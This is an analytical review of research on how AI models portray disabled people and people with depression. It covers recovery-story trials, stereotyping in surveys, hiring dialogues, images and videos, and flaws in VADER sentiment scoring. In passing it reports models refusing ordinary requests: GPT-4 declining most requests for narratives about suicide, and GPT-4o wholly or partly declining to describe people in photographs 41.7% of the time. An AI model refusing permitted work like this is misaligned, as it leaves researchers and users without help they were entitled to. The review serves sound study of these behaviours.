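*Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of online recorded recovery narratives* (Slade, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues, 2024) tested the site with 739 adults in England who, in the previous five years, had experienced psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can involve hearing voices or holding delusions. Half got access immediately and the other half after 52 weeks. The main outcome was quality of life on a scale from 1 to 7. Both groups began at 3.7 and ended at about 4.1. The difference between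 them, adjusted for starting scores, was 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.21), far below the 0.25 the researchers had chosen as the smallest worthwhile improvement. The site made no clear difference to distress, hope, self-confidence or meaning in life either.

A parallel trial, NEON-O, had a better result among 1,023 people with other mental health problems. Their quality of life improved by 0.13 more than the control group's (0.01 to 0.26), about half the 0.25 threshold, and they reported a stronger sense of meaning in life. The site cost £12,526 for each additional year of life in full health, compared with £110,501 in the psychosis trial and the £30,000 limit that the researchers used. Slade and colleagues recommend the site only for people without recent psychosis.

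The psychosis trial may have underestimated the effect. Of the 370 people given immediate access to the stories, 66 never opened one, and some participants later said they had joined to get the payment vouchers. In the control group, 43% read recovery narratives elsewhere. People who rated at least one story as making them feel "much more hopeful" ended the year 0.34 points above the control group, with less distress. But people who were already recovering may have found the stories more hopeful, so this comparison cannot show that the stories caused the improvement.

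The researchers found no serious harm that they could attribute to the site. Hospital admissions and other serious events were about as common in the control group (116) as among people with access (107). However, the researchers recorded only serious events and say they cannot draw a definitive conclusion about safety. Readers also rated how stories affected their hope, reporting more hope in just over half of the ratings and less in 8.8%. Critics of uplifting portrayals would expect some stories to discourage readers, but the ratings do not show why these did.

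### An ordinary good life

The defence of positive portrayals of disability starts from a history in which disability was usually portrayed as a tragedy, since suicide prevention offers little reason to write cheerfully about blindness or deafness. For decades the comedian Jerry Lewis hosted an American telethon that raised money for people with muscular dystrophy. In a 1990 magazine article, he imagined having the disease and wrote that he would have to learn to be good at being "half a person". Disabled activists, some of whom had appeared on the telethon as children, protested against it for years. To them, a portrayal of a contented disabled person would have corrected the usual tragic story.

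The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes gives this position its most careful statement in *The Minority Body* (2016). Many people assume that disability would make a life worse even in a society without prejudice, which Barnes calls the *bad-difference* view. She defends a *mere-difference* view, in which being disabled makes someone different from most people but does not by itself make them worse off overall. Barnes compares disability to being gay or being a woman, which can also bring particular disadvantages without making a life worse as a whole. She accepts that disability can involve pain, fatigue and lost opportunities, and that *becoming* disabled can be very hard because a person has to rebuild a life arranged around a different body.

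Barnes relies heavily on what disabled people say about their own lives. She has support from surveys in which many of them report a good quality of life. A sceptic may answer that people learn to be satisfied with what they can get. Barnes replies that the same reasoning would let us dismiss what any contented minority says about itself, and that we need an independent reason to think a person's preferences are distorted before we overrule them.

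Barnes uses Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice against critics of uplifting portrayals. A listener who expects tragedy will disbelieve a disabled person who says she is happy, and assume she is in denial or putting on a brave face. Fricker's concept fits this person better than it fits someone whose despair nobody believes, because prejudice against disabled people causes the disbelief in her case. Barnes also argues that disability pride, the public celebration of being disabled, gives disabled people ideas for making sense of their lives that a culture of pity had withheld.

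The neurodiversity movement makes a similar case for autism and some other conditions, which it regards as natural variation that society should accommodate. In *Don't Mourn for Us* (1993), the autistic activist Jim Sinclair told parents that no normal child was hidden behind their child's autism. Sinclair argued that they were grieving for a child they had expected but who had never existed, while their real child needed them.

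These arguments support cheerful portrayals more than they support the uplifting arc. If disability is a mere difference, a disabled narrator doesn't need to have overcome anything. She can complain about her landlord, look forward to a concert and mention her wheelchair only because the lift is broken. The arc would present her disability as a misfortune she had to come to terms with, which is close to the view Barnes rejects.

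These arguments also extend poorly to depression. Barnes limits her theory to physical disability. Some people who have experienced psychosis or mania value parts of it, and the Mad Pride movement defends their right to do so, but depression consists largely of suffering. Few people with depression would describe the inability to feel pleasure as just another way of being human. A hopeful portrayal of depression has to offer relief or a way of coping, so its defenders need the evidence from the trials.

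### How far the evidence reaches

The stories in those trials included the narrators' difficulties. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues based their main analysis on personal stories of coping with a suicidal crisis, and their review excluded three interventions that dealt with depression or anxiety but not suicidal thoughts. They suggest that vulnerable people may benefit most because they identify with the narrator or find the story more useful. Martin's article described his crisis and how he got help. The first invented post, whose writer says that depression taught her who she is, mentions therapy and friends but describes no crisis and gives almost no detail, so someone who is suicidal might find nothing in it to recognise or copy. The NEON site showed every narrative unedited, partly because the researchers feared that editing might remove something important.

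The trials compared hopeful stories with articles about vaccination, building projects and the Boy Scouts. The review excluded any trial whose control group saw material about suicide. Its results therefore suggest that hopeful stories are better for vulnerable people than unrelated articles, but they cannot show whether hopeful stories are better than honest accounts of ongoing distress.

The Werther effect doesn't fill that gap either. The evidence for it concerns reports of suicide, particularly repeated or sensational ones. The second invented post is not a report of suicide, and its writer is in debt and tired of her tablets. WHO's guidance contains no advice to remove money trouble, exhaustion or failed treatments from stories about mental illness, so a developer could follow all of it and still keep that post, perhaps with a helpline number beneath it.

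The model-written posts that critics describe conflict with some of the WHO guidance. WHO warns journalists not to give one person a "heroic or miraculous status", because readers in crisis may feel that such a recovery is beyond them. Disabled critics object to the supercrip for much the same reason. WHO also recommends varied stories about several people and cautions against flooding a community with coverage of suicide, even if it is educational.

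Hopeful stories may also work partly because they are rare. They made up less than a tenth of the Austrian coverage in 2005. In *Young adult perspectives on media content related to suicide in South India*, young adults read hopeful articles designed by researchers and often remarked on how different they were from ordinary news. One man had not seen "even a small paragraph" of the kind in a newspaper, and had read only about people who had killed themselves. A model whose stories nearly always end in acceptance makes hopeful stories common, and no trial has tested how another one affects a reader who has already seen many.

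The South Indian articles suggest that a story written to order can still encourage people, so machine authorship may not be a problem in itself. Models also readily produce hopeful text. *Evaluating the Quality of Suicide-Related Narratives Generated by Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a conference abstract, describes a pilot in which researchers made 100 requests to GPT-4 for news reports, fiction and influencers' posts about suicide. The model refused most of them. All 32 texts that the researchers analysed contained a message of hope, and 23 described alternatives to suicide. The figures are slightly unreliable, since the 78 exclusions and 32 inclusions reported add up to more than the 100 responses. The pilot also examined only the content of the texts, not their effect on readers.

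*Perfectly to a Tee* (2024) comes closer to a test of AI-written hopeful stories. Its researchers built a system that adapts a story to a young adult's own difficult thoughts, and asked how users judged these stories against human-written ones on qualities such as authenticity and how well they conveyed a lesson. These judgements don't measure whether the stories helped, since people can admire a story that leaves their suicidal thinking or quality of life unchanged. The researchers also gave the model much more than a bare persona prompt does, including narratives and mental health content from earlier interventions, guidelines for the story and a description of what was troubling the reader. A model that receives only "Imagine you are a person with depression" has no particular reader to help and no real crisis to describe.

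## The case that the real fault is stereotyping, both rosy and grim

When a persona prompt mentions only a disability, the model fills in the rest of the person from its defaults. Some researchers think this is where portrayals go wrong, whether they turn out cheerful or bleak. In their view, models replace individuals with a stereotype, and the uplifting story is only one version of it.

Researchers can test whether models stereotype disabled people or are simply too cheerful about disability. If they stereotype, the same model might write a glowing post as a disabled person and then report a miserable life on a questionnaire. Its disabled characters would also resemble one another more than real disabled people do. A model that was simply too cheerful would be cheerful in every kind of text.

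### Warm but incompetent

*Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026) uses a definition of stereotypes from social science. People who know little about a group remember whatever most distinguishes it from other groups, and treat that feature as typical. Most disabled people do not use a wheelchair, but nearly everyone who uses one is disabled, so a wheelchair comes to mind first. A stereotype exaggerates the differences between groups and the similarity within each group. It doesn't have to be hostile, and it may be true of many members.

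A second idea, the *stereotype content model*, explains how praise and condescension can go together. Psychologists use it to study how warm and how competent people think a group is. People tend to see disabled people as warm but not very competent, a combination that attracts pity. Someone who holds this view can call a disabled colleague lovely and brave and still not trust her to meet a deadline.

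Stereotypes vary between conditions. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people saw those with psychotic conditions as hostile as well as incompetent. Models that have absorbed these attitudes should portray some mental illnesses more negatively than blindness or deafness.

### Filling in a form as a disabled person

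In *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling*, Bombieri and Rospocher (2025) asked four models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2) to act as a person living in the United States and answer 13 multiple-choice questions about themselves. Each model filled in the survey 200 times as an unspecified person and 200 times for each of several added descriptions, such as "a woman" or "a person with a disability".

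The unspecified person was nearly always a white, American-born professional of about 30 who worked full time and had no disability. Average life satisfaction ranged from 7.4 to 8.06 out of 10, compared with 5.96 in a real survey. Gemma 3 produced only seven different questionnaires in 200 attempts, and OLMo 2, the most varied model, produced 75.

Adding a disability changed more answers than adding a sex or an ethnicity. The disabled respondents were older, had less education and usually earned much less. They often worked shorter hours or not at all, and almost all the divorced respondents were disabled. They were also less satisfied with their lives; Gemma 3's average rating was just 4.3. Yet Bombieri and Rospocher, working with Ponzetto, had found that models write excessively optimistic social media posts as disabled people. Models may imitate inspirational posts when asked to write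 a post, and statistics about deprivation when asked to fill in a form.

Some of these answers reflect real inequality, since disabled Americans earn less on average, and a single questionnaire from a poor, divorced and dissatisfied disabled woman is believable. The clearest sign of a stereotype is a lack of variation where real people vary. For example, the models almost always made the disabled respondent female, although census figures show roughly equal numbers of men and women. But the disabled respondents' answers varied more overall than the unspecified person's, so the models stereotype everybody, including the unspecified person, whom they portray as a contented professional.

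Models also make assumptions about people who merely ask about disability. In *Who's Asking?*, Panda, Hari and colleagues (2025) gave eight models everyday questions and told them to guess the traits of each writer. Llama 3.1 8B guessed that the writer was male for 83.1% of questions that did not mention disability. When the question mentioned a sensory or cognitive disorder, another Llama model guessed male only 6.4% of the time. The two largest models guessed most often, answering 89.9% of the time on average when a question mentioned disability, compared with 49.1% for the smallest three. The instructions told models to choose an option for each trait, so the guesses are better evidence of the models' associations than of what they would say unprompted.

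### Worse answers to the same question

A model that has learned a stereotype of disabled people may also give poor advice. Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025), in *AccessEval*, wrote 234 ordinary questions on subjects such as education, finance and healthcare, then rewrote each one for nine kinds of disability, making 2,106 more. For example, "How can parents support children's education at home?" became a question about children with vision impairments. They put all the questions to 21 models and compared the answers to the original and rewritten versions.

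The errors reported for Llama 3.1 8B fit the third view well. The model suggested wheelchair accommodations for people with visual impairments, and Braille, audio descriptions and screen readers for people who could not hear. Its suggestions apparently reflected that the person was disabled, but not which disability they had.

Three automatic measures covered sentiment, how favourably an answer presented people, and its quality as judged by another model. The results show how often the answer to the disability question scored at least 5% worse than the answer to the ordinary one:

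| Measure | Range across the 21 models |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | 50.0% to 61.7% |
| Social regard | 46.6% to 61.3% |
| Quality | 22.8% to 56.8% |

These percentages are less alarming than they look. If scores varied only by chance, nearly half of the disability answers could still score worse, and the measure ignores answers that improved. An answer that has to discuss pain or discrimination may also score badly on sentiment without being prejudiced. Average scores are more informative, and Panda, Agarwal and Patel found that they declined significantly on all three measures for Llama 3.1 8B when questions concerned visual impairment.

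They conclude that larger models make fewer factual errors but are not reliably better on tone or stereotyping. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of answers with lower quality fell from 56.8% in the smallest model to 34.7% in the largest, while the share with lower regard rose from 52.1% to 58.9%. A model can therefore explain correctly what a screen reader is for and still fail to describe its user as an ordinary person.

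### An asset and a problem in the same conversation

The best examples of praise mixed with doubt come from job applications. Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ABLEIST*, had six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.1, write conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate for a job as a teacher or software developer. The candidate's age and experience stayed the same, while disability, gender, nationality and caste varied. The researchers produced 2,820 conversations from 47 candidate profiles and looked for eight kinds of harm, including these five:

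| Measure | What it counts | Example from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Inspiration porn | Admiring a candidate for an identity instead of qualifications | "Kiran's background could be inspiring for students" |
| Superhumanisation | Crediting an identity with extraordinary talent or resilience | An autistic developer might write "bug-free code" |
| Tokenism | Valuing a candidate mainly for advancing diversity | Hiring him "could significantly enhance our company's diversity" |
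| Infantilisation | Doubting a candidate's competence or independence | "Would his disability hinder that?" |
| Anticipated ableism | Treating other people's possible prejudice as a concern | "Some parents or students might be unsure about a blind teacher" |

In one conversation generated by GPT-4.1, managers discuss Kiran, a candidate for a teaching job who is transgender, has cerebral palsy and comes from the Dalit community, which Indian society long confined to stigmatised work. One manager says that this combination is "significant for our diversity", then warns that "there could be resistance from parents". Neither the compliment nor the warning concerns whether Kiran can teach. Removing either remark would still reduce Kiran to a gain for the school's diversity figures or a risk with parents. The managers would still need to discuss Kiran's teaching experience and ask what adjustments,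 if any, Kiran wants.

Superhumanisation was most common for autistic candidates. The remark about bug-free code sounds generous, but it sets a standard no programmer meets, so an autistic developer whose code has ordinary bugs would be a disappointment.

At least one of the eight harms appeared in 99.7% of conversations about a disabled candidate, compared with 43.3% of conversations about a candidate with no stated identity. Inspiration porn, tokenism and anticipated ableism were 40 to 58 times as common for disabled candidates. The three kinds of praise increased by a further 10% to 51% on average when the candidate also belonged to a marginalised gender or caste, but by only 6% when the candidate also had a dominant identity, such as being a man or a Brahmin.

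The 99.7% figure partly reflects how broad the measures are. They flagged more than two-fifths of conversations about a candidate with no stated disability. One measure, *technoableism*, counts any suggestion that technology fixes or overcomes a disability. Its examples include a manager saying that with the right tools, people like the candidate "can be just as productive as anyone else", which a blind applicant might well say in an interview. The measures also treat inspirational praise as a harm in Indian settings, although Phutane and Vashistha's Indian participants mostly found such praise encouraging. But being praised is different from having praise replace one's qualifications, and the gap between disabled and other candidates is too wide for loose definitions to explain fully.

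### The grateful autistic colleague

*Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture in a milder setting. The researchers had GPT-4o mini play four students who had to finish a group assignment by five o'clock. In each of the 120 runs, one student was autistic and the others knew it. Each student had the autistic role in a quarter of the runs. After each conversation, the researchers asked the simulated students how it had gone.

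The non-autistic students said they treated an autistic partner differently because of autism 77% of the time. The autistic students, however, rated how much their autism had led others to treat them differently at only 2.18 out of 10, and how well others treated them at 9.21. They also said they had difficulties with non-autistic partners 76% of the time. Together, these answers portray an autistic character who struggles constantly, depends on patient colleagues and is very happy with how they behave.

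This character is both a rosy stereotype and a grim one. The other students are kind, everyone feels included, and the work gets done. But the simulated students' answers repeatedly make success depend on non-autistic people explaining things clearly and checking that the autistic student is comfortable. Park and colleagues contrast this with the *double empathy problem*, an autistic researcher's idea that both sides contribute to misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people.

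The answers depended on how the researchers worded the question. When they asked non-autistic students whether an autistic partner's autism had caused difficulties, 35% of answers were yes. When they asked only whether there had been difficulties, 58% of answers were yes for autistic partners and 43% for non-autistic ones. The model may have learned not to blame autism openly while still portraying autistic people as harder to work with. However, the study tested one small model, and several of its questions prompted the model to treat autism as important.

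### Wheelchairs, dark rooms and imagined feelings

Uniformity is easier to see in pictures than in text. For *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, Lichtenberg and colleagues generated 119,680 images with 17 models, using prompts such as "Photo of a disabled Person reading a book". The prompts covered mobility, sight, hearing and speech, but not mental illness. When asked for a "disabled" person with no further detail, every model mostly produced wheelchair users. Elderly white women appeared 11.4 times as often among people labelled disabled as among people with no stated impairment, while young white women appeared about a third as often. In one large group of images, the most common words in automatic captions included "wheelchair", "woman", "elderly" and "smiling". These pictures are cheerful, but they give little indication that disabled people can also be young, deaf or annoyed.

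The researchers measured variety with the *Vendi score*, which estimates how many distinct kinds of image a set contains. A program compares every pair among *n* images and arranges the similarities in a table. It divides the table by *n*, finds its eigenvalues λ, and calculates

$$\text{Vendi score} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

The score ranges from 1, if all the images are identical, to *n*, if they have nothing in common. Of ten groups of images sorted by appearance, the two dominated by wheelchairs had the lowest scores, at 1.96 each. A group of mostly young men at desks, many with no impairment, scored nearly as low, at 2.05. This again suggests that models produce stock types for everyone, but with even less variety for disabled people.

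Tian and colleagues found that two image models, Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3, portrayed mental illness more negatively than physical and sensory disabilities. They asked the models for photos of people with depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder, and of people who were blind, deaf or had limited mobility. Human raters then compared pairs of images and chose the one with the more negative mood. They picked the image of mental illness in 46 of 48 judgements for Stable Diffusion XL and 41 of 48 for DALL·E 3. DALL·E 3 in particular tended to show people with mental disorders alone in dim rooms. An image of depression can reasonably look sad, but these settings leave out the many people with depression who go to work.

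Raters found DALL·E 3's images of mental illness more negative than Stable Diffusion XL's in 66 of 93 judgements, even though DALL·E 3 had much stronger safeguards against harmful images and was designed to portray people more diversely. Tian and colleagues suggest that such safeguards can amplify stereotypes by adding exaggerated detail. The evidence is thin, because there were only three raters, none recruited for experience of disability, and the models differ in many other ways. Tian and colleagues also claim that DALL·E 3 widened the gap between mental illness and other disabilities, but in their results the gap was, if anything, smaller.

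*Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, 2026) tested how 15 models described people in 200 realistic synthetic photographs. Each model described the person once from a prompt that didn't mention disability, then nine more times after being told that the person might have a particular kind of disability. In the paper's example, the description of a person working at a tidy desk changed to "withdrawn and tense" once the prompt mentioned mental health, and it presented the lighting as a possible sign of emotional strain.

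Another model compared the descriptions and counted inferences that the plain description did not support. These appeared in 2.7% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 94.3% of Gemma 3 4B's, with most models between 25% and 76%. Open stereotyping, which included unjustified inspiration, never exceeded 10.3%. GPT-4o's low figure is partly misleading because the model wholly or partly declined to describe the person 41.7% of the time. The prompt also asked models to describe the person "considering" the disability, so a model that speculated was to some extent following instructions.

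The researchers treat admiration and pity as the same mistake. The photograph supports a caption that calls the office worker resilient no more than one that calls her anxious.

### Why changing the tone would not be enough

If models rely on stereotypes, a developer who adjusts only how positive they sound will get a happier or sadder version of the same stereotype. *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (Flathers, Smith and colleagues, 2026) incidentally illustrates this. The researchers gave OpenAI's video model Sora 2 the one-word prompt "Depression" 100 times, half through the consumer app, which adds its own processing to the underlying model, and half through the developer interface.

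In the app, 39 of 50 videos moved towards hope or relief, compared with seven of 50 from the developer interface. A typical app video shows a figure under a personal storm cloud who turns to a bright window and is smiling outdoors by the ninth second, while a typical developer video shows someone in a grey hoodie sitting on a bed throughout. Yet across both sets, 98% of the figures were alone, 93% were seated and 88% looked between 20 and 30 years old. Hoodies, windows and rain also recurred. The app added a recovery but still left out older people, parents with children at home, and people who are depressed around others.

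The two sets differed in more than their endings. The app videos had more scene changes, and two-thirds of them showed someone standing, walking or floating, compared with 12% of the developer interface videos. The people who coded the videos also knew which set each came from. Even so, replacing the app's endings with the developer interface's would not have shown viewers a wider range of people with depression.

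Panda, Yadav and Malviya tried to reduce unsupported inference directly. A more careful prompt cut the share of descriptions containing it from 39.1% to 4.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 94.3% to 31.9% for Gemma 3 4B. Open stereotyping almost disappeared. But the share of Claude's descriptions that presented the person less favourably than the plain version fell only from 90.8% to 84.2%. Unsupported inference and negative tone can evidently change separately, so developers cannot assume that reducing one will reduce the other.

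A model describing a photograph can avoid stereotyping by mentioning only what is visible. A model asked to write a post as a person with depression has to invent the details. It could vary them, so that across many posts some people recover, some do not, and some mostly complain about everyday problems. But a fair range of stories would include despairing ones, and a suicidal reader might come across one. People who blame stereotyping can explain well what is wrong with a thousand similar posts, but they have yet to explain how a model should choose the ending of a single post.

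### Whether rosy portrayals need a test of their own

Critics of toxic positivity can accept this argument and still object to treating rosy and grim stereotypes alike. A grim stereotype may at least be recognised as harmful, whereas a rosy one looks like good behaviour. Bombieri and colleagues warn that text full of positive words can still be biased. Phutane, Jung and colleagues ran their hiring conversations through four widely used detectors of toxic or harmful content, including OpenAI's moderation model and Google's Perspective API, and none of the detectors flagged any of the conversations.

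Those detectors also missed the insults in the conversations, such as a manager asking how a blind woman would manage a classroom. The tools look for abuse, but hiring managers can demean a candidate in polite language. The tools' failure therefore shows a need for better tests of polite prejudice in general, not only of praise.

The argument for a separate test is stronger when researchers measure sentiment. *AccessEval* and the vision-language audit both counted cases in which sentiment fell after a mention of disability. A model that gushed about a disabled person's courage would score higher and so appear to treat that person well. A developer who used that score as a target would reward inspirational portrayals. Sentiment scores can also miss an uplifting story arc. The narration in Sora's app videos and developer videos had almost the same average sentiment, although recoveries were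 more than five times as common in the app videos.

Testing for rosy stereotypes therefore requires people to judge what a text assumes about a person. In the hiring study, experts with disabilities helped refine the definitions, and three of the researchers then labelled conversations. The researchers' agreement rose from 0.37 to 0.71 over three rounds of discussion, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The disabled annotators who read Smith and colleagues' short stories agreed with each other much less. Discussion makes labels more consistent, but it can remove real disagreement among disabled people about which compliments are insulting, and a detector trained on the agreed labels will not reflect that disagreement.

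## How model-written posts compare with what disabled people write

The best-known evidence that models write too cheerfully about disability comes from automatic scores of tone, which have many weaknesses. Bombieri and colleagues used these scores to compare Reddit posts by disabled people with posts that three models wrote in the voice of disabled people. Almost every model-written post scored as positive, while just over half of the Reddit posts scored as negative. How much this gap shows about disability depends on how the program scores posts and which human posts make a fair comparison.

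### How the researchers built the comparison

In each prompt, Bombieri and colleagues told the model to imagine being a person with a disability, autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression. They then asked it to write a social media post in which the person introduced themselves and did one of six things, such as describing the day's activities, sharing the emotions they had felt or asking the community a question. Only one of the six tasks was about experiences of disability. They ran all 36 combinations of person and task ten times on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B, which produced 360 posts per model and 1,080 in total. They produced another 1,080 by telling the models to imagine being "a person".

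The human posts came from six Reddit forums: r/disability, r/blind, r/autism, r/depression, r/deaf and r/cerebralpalsy. Relatives and doctors also write there, so the researchers had Mixtral pick out first-person posts whose writers mentioned their own disability. Because Mixtral was right only 78% of the time, three people checked a random sample of 1,550 posts and kept 1,249, which the paper rounds to 1,250. These posts were slightly shorter on average than the models' posts.

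One program, VADER, then labelled each post positive or negative, and another looked for signs of depression.

| Writer | Posts | Positive | Signs of depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 360 | 99.7% | None |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 360 | 96.4% | 4.2%, all moderate |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 360 | Between the other two | One post, moderate |
| Reddit users | 1,249 | About 47% | 46.7%, including 20.4% severe |

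In the preliminary version of the study, Bombieri and colleagues add that the few model-written posts with signs of depression all came from depression personas. Each model wrote 60 posts as a person with depression, so the program found moderate signs in a quarter of Gemini's, one of Mixtral's and none of GPT-4o mini's. It found none in the 900 posts the models wrote as people with other disabilities. Gemini's result is easy to overlook in the overall percentages, but it shows that the models differed considerably on the persona where signs of depression were most expected.

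### Exhaustion and being tired

The researchers also looked for words that appeared significantly more often in either the models' posts or the Reddit posts. Among words that a standard dictionary links to an emotion, "grateful", "proud", "joy" and "journey" were typical of the models, and "job", "pain", "doctor", "money" and "hate" were typical of Reddit.

The models did write about hardship, but usually with abstract nouns. Their posts typically used "exhaustion", "sadness" and "challenges", while Reddit users wrote "tired", "crying" and "problem". The models also favoured "accessibility", "inclusion" and "barriers", which is the vocabulary of the social model of disability, while Reddit users wrote about "insurance" and "SSDI", a US disability benefit. A reader who holds the social model might therefore approve of the models' vocabulary but still notice that their posts don't describe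 people claiming benefits.

"Alex" was one of the most distinctive words in the models' posts, ranking above "inclusion" and "grateful", apparently because the models so often gave their narrator that name. This supports the view that models write a stock character, though Reddit users also have little reason to give their first names.

Bombieri and colleagues identified the uplifting arc by reading the posts. In one of their examples, Mixtral's narrator with depression describes days when it is hard to get out of bed, then talks about self-care and the resilience of the human spirit, and tells readers they are not alone. Gemini's autistic narrator begins with loud noises and bright lights and ends proud of the "unique perspectives and talents" that autism brings. The Reddit excerpts end differently. One writer on r/autism is so overwhelmed that even simple tasks and conversations are unbearable,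 and another on r/depression has tried seeing friends and going for walks without feeling any better.

The arc is the study's most interesting finding but also its least well measured. The researchers illustrate it with a few excerpts but don't count how many posts follow it, and they leave the analysis of narrative structure to future work. Readers who knew which posts came from a model may also have been quicker to see the arc in those posts.

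### Models are cheerful about everyone

The posts by "a person" were also almost all positive and free of signs of depression. In a typical one, Gemini's narrator does yoga and laundry, eats homemade pasta and watches the sunset, and calls it a "Perfect ending to a perfect day". Much of the difference between the models' posts and those on Reddit therefore comes from the models' tendency to write cheerful social media posts for any imaginary person, disabled or not.

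The disabled personas were slightly gloomier than the generic ones. All three models used proportionally fewer words linked to joy and more linked to sadness when they wrote as a disabled person. Of the emotional words that distinguished disabled personas from generic ones, 39% were negative, compared with 21% of those that distinguished generic personas. This doesn't fit well with the idea that models overcompensate for prejudice against disabled people in particular, which should make disabled personas sound happier than generic ones. They did sound prouder, since "proud", "strength" and "victory" were typical of them.

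The two groups of personas also wrote about different topics. The words "career", "festival", "adventure" and "dinner" were typical of the generic personas, while the disabled personas were more likely to write about inclusion, advocacy and acceptance. Some of this contrast comes from the prompts, because one in six asked the disabled persona about disability. The matching prompt asked the generic persona for "experiences related to your status", an unclear request that could have produced almost any kind of post.

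The arc of growing through challenges and reaching acceptance separates the two groups of posts more clearly than tone does. Bombieri and colleagues report that it was largely absent from the generic posts, which mostly describe a day. This suggests that mentioning a disability prompts the model to tell a story of personal change. But "a person with depression" also gives the model a problem to build that story around, which "a person" does not. A better control would be a person with a difficulty other than disability, such as a recent divorce or job loss. If those posts followed the same arc, it would be the models' way of writing about any misfortune. The criticism would then be that they treat disability as a misfortune, and the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes rejects the view that it is one.

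### How one word can make a post positive

VADER uses a list of about 7,500 words, abbreviations and emoticons. Hutto and Gilbert (2014), in *VADER*, had ten people rate each one from −4 to +4 and took the average. "Okay" scores 0.9, "good" 1.9 and "great" 3.1, while "sucks" scores −1.5 and "horrible" −2.5. The program adds up the scores in a text, with adjustments for such things as negation, capital letters and exclamation marks. It then converts the total, *x*, into a number between −1 and 1:

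$$\text{score} = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2 + 15}}$$

Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, set the constant at 15. Bombieri and colleagues called a post positive if it scored above 0.05 and negative if it scored below −0.05, which are the thresholds in the original paper. A score of 0.05 requires a total of only

$$x = 0.05\sqrt{\frac{15}{1 - 0.05^2}} \approx 0.19.$$

A single "okay" in an otherwise neutral post gives a score of 0.23, so VADER would label the whole post positive. Here is an invented post by someone who is plainly struggling:

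> My sister was great on the phone. The nights are horrible. I have been up since three and the rent was due on Monday.

Only "great" and "horrible" affect the score. Their values add up to 0.6, which gives a score of 0.15, so the post is classified as positive. The sleeplessness and the unpaid rent have no effect because the words that describe them are rated neutral.

VADER also halves the scores of words before the first "but" and raises the scores of words after it by half. If the invented writer had joined her first two sentences ("My sister was great on the phone but the nights are horrible"), the post would have scored −0.49. With the two halves reversed, it would have scored 0.66, although all three versions state the same facts.

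If a narrator following the uplifting arc describes hardship, writes "but" and then describes growth, this rule halves the weight of the hardship and increases the weight of the growth. The rule makes sense for a short remark about a restaurant, where the second half usually gives the verdict, but less sense for a 200-word post, where one "but" near the start changes the weight of everything else.

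Hutto and Gilbert tested VADER on tweets and on sentence-length extracts from film reviews, product reviews and newspaper opinion pieces. Its scores for tweets correlated strongly (0.88) with the average judgement of 20 people. For longer texts, vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example* recommends a demonstration that splits them into sentences first. A long post scored whole can accumulate a large positive or negative total, because VADER adds up its words' scores without dividing by the number of words. That may be why only two of the Reddit posts were neutral. The threshold could matter too. vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* gives 0.5 as the usual one, ten times the figure in the original paper, and the invented post would be neutral by that standard.

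Other researchers have found VADER unreliable on posts like these. Sharma and Sirts (2024), in *Context is Important in Depressive Language*, labelled 200 Reddit posts by hand and found that VADER matched their labels 69% of the time. It was slightly more accurate overall than the alternative they tried, but they rejected it because it confused positive and negative posts more often. *Sentiment Analysis of the COVID-related r/Depression Posts* (2021) tested VADER and two similar tools on 11,807 texts, and all three agreed on fewer than half. VADER and one of the others agreed on 7,516 and rated 38% of those positive, a surprisingly high share for a forum about depression.

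VADER has particular trouble with flat descriptions of terrible events. In *AIPsy-Affect*, Keeman (2026) scored short scenes that a clinical psychologist had written to evoke an emotion without naming it. The 24 grief scenes had a median score of 0.058, so at least half would count as positive. Scenes meant to evoke admiration had a median of −0.19. These scenes are an extreme case, since the psychologist removed the words that VADER looks for. But people who have been ill for years also write like this. The post about the pharmacy, the $400 and the new tablets contains hardly any emotional words.

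These errors probably do not create the gap between the models and Reddit. They may even understate it, because VADER can miss distress that Reddit users describe flatly, while the model-written posts express gratitude and excitement outright. The errors do make GPT-4o mini's 99.7% poor evidence of how much hardship its posts mentioned, and therefore of toxic positivity, though it is still good evidence that the posts nearly always contained more positive words than negative ones.

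The depression detector has other problems. It won a 2022 contest in which 31 teams built programs to sort social media posts by whether they showed no, moderate or severe depression. The task was difficult. Agirrezabal and Amann (2022), in *KUCST@LT-EDI-ACL2022*, scored 0.439 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and six teams finished below them. The organisers took the posts from Reddit, so the winning program may have learned to recognise how distressed people write there. It might miss the same symptoms if a model described them in tidy paragraphs. It also classifies only the text and cannot establish whether the writer has depression.

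### Why people write to a forum

People often post on a forum because they need something from it, so someone whose benefits claim has just failed has more reason to write to r/disability than someone who had an ordinary day at work. Bombieri and colleagues reply that the forums' own descriptions present them as places to share experiences and make friends, and that none was set up specifically for venting. But people decide what they use a forum for, and the words "advice", "anyone", "wondering" and "vent" were all typical of the Reddit posts.

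The filter strengthened this tendency by keeping only posts in which the writer mentioned a disability. A deaf person recommending a television series on r/deaf might not mention being deaf, in which case the filter would have removed the post.

The models had to introduce themselves. People rarely describe their worst experiences when introducing themselves to strangers, so even a model that imitated disabled people perfectly would have sounded more cheerful than r/depression. The word lists show how strongly the prompts shaped the posts. "Share" and "community" were the most distinctive of all the models' emotional words, and both come from the prompts, which asked the persona to share things and ask the community a question. "Introduce", "name", "experiences" and "today" also ranked high in the full list. "Proud" and "grateful" appear in none of the prompts, so the models supplied those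 themselves.

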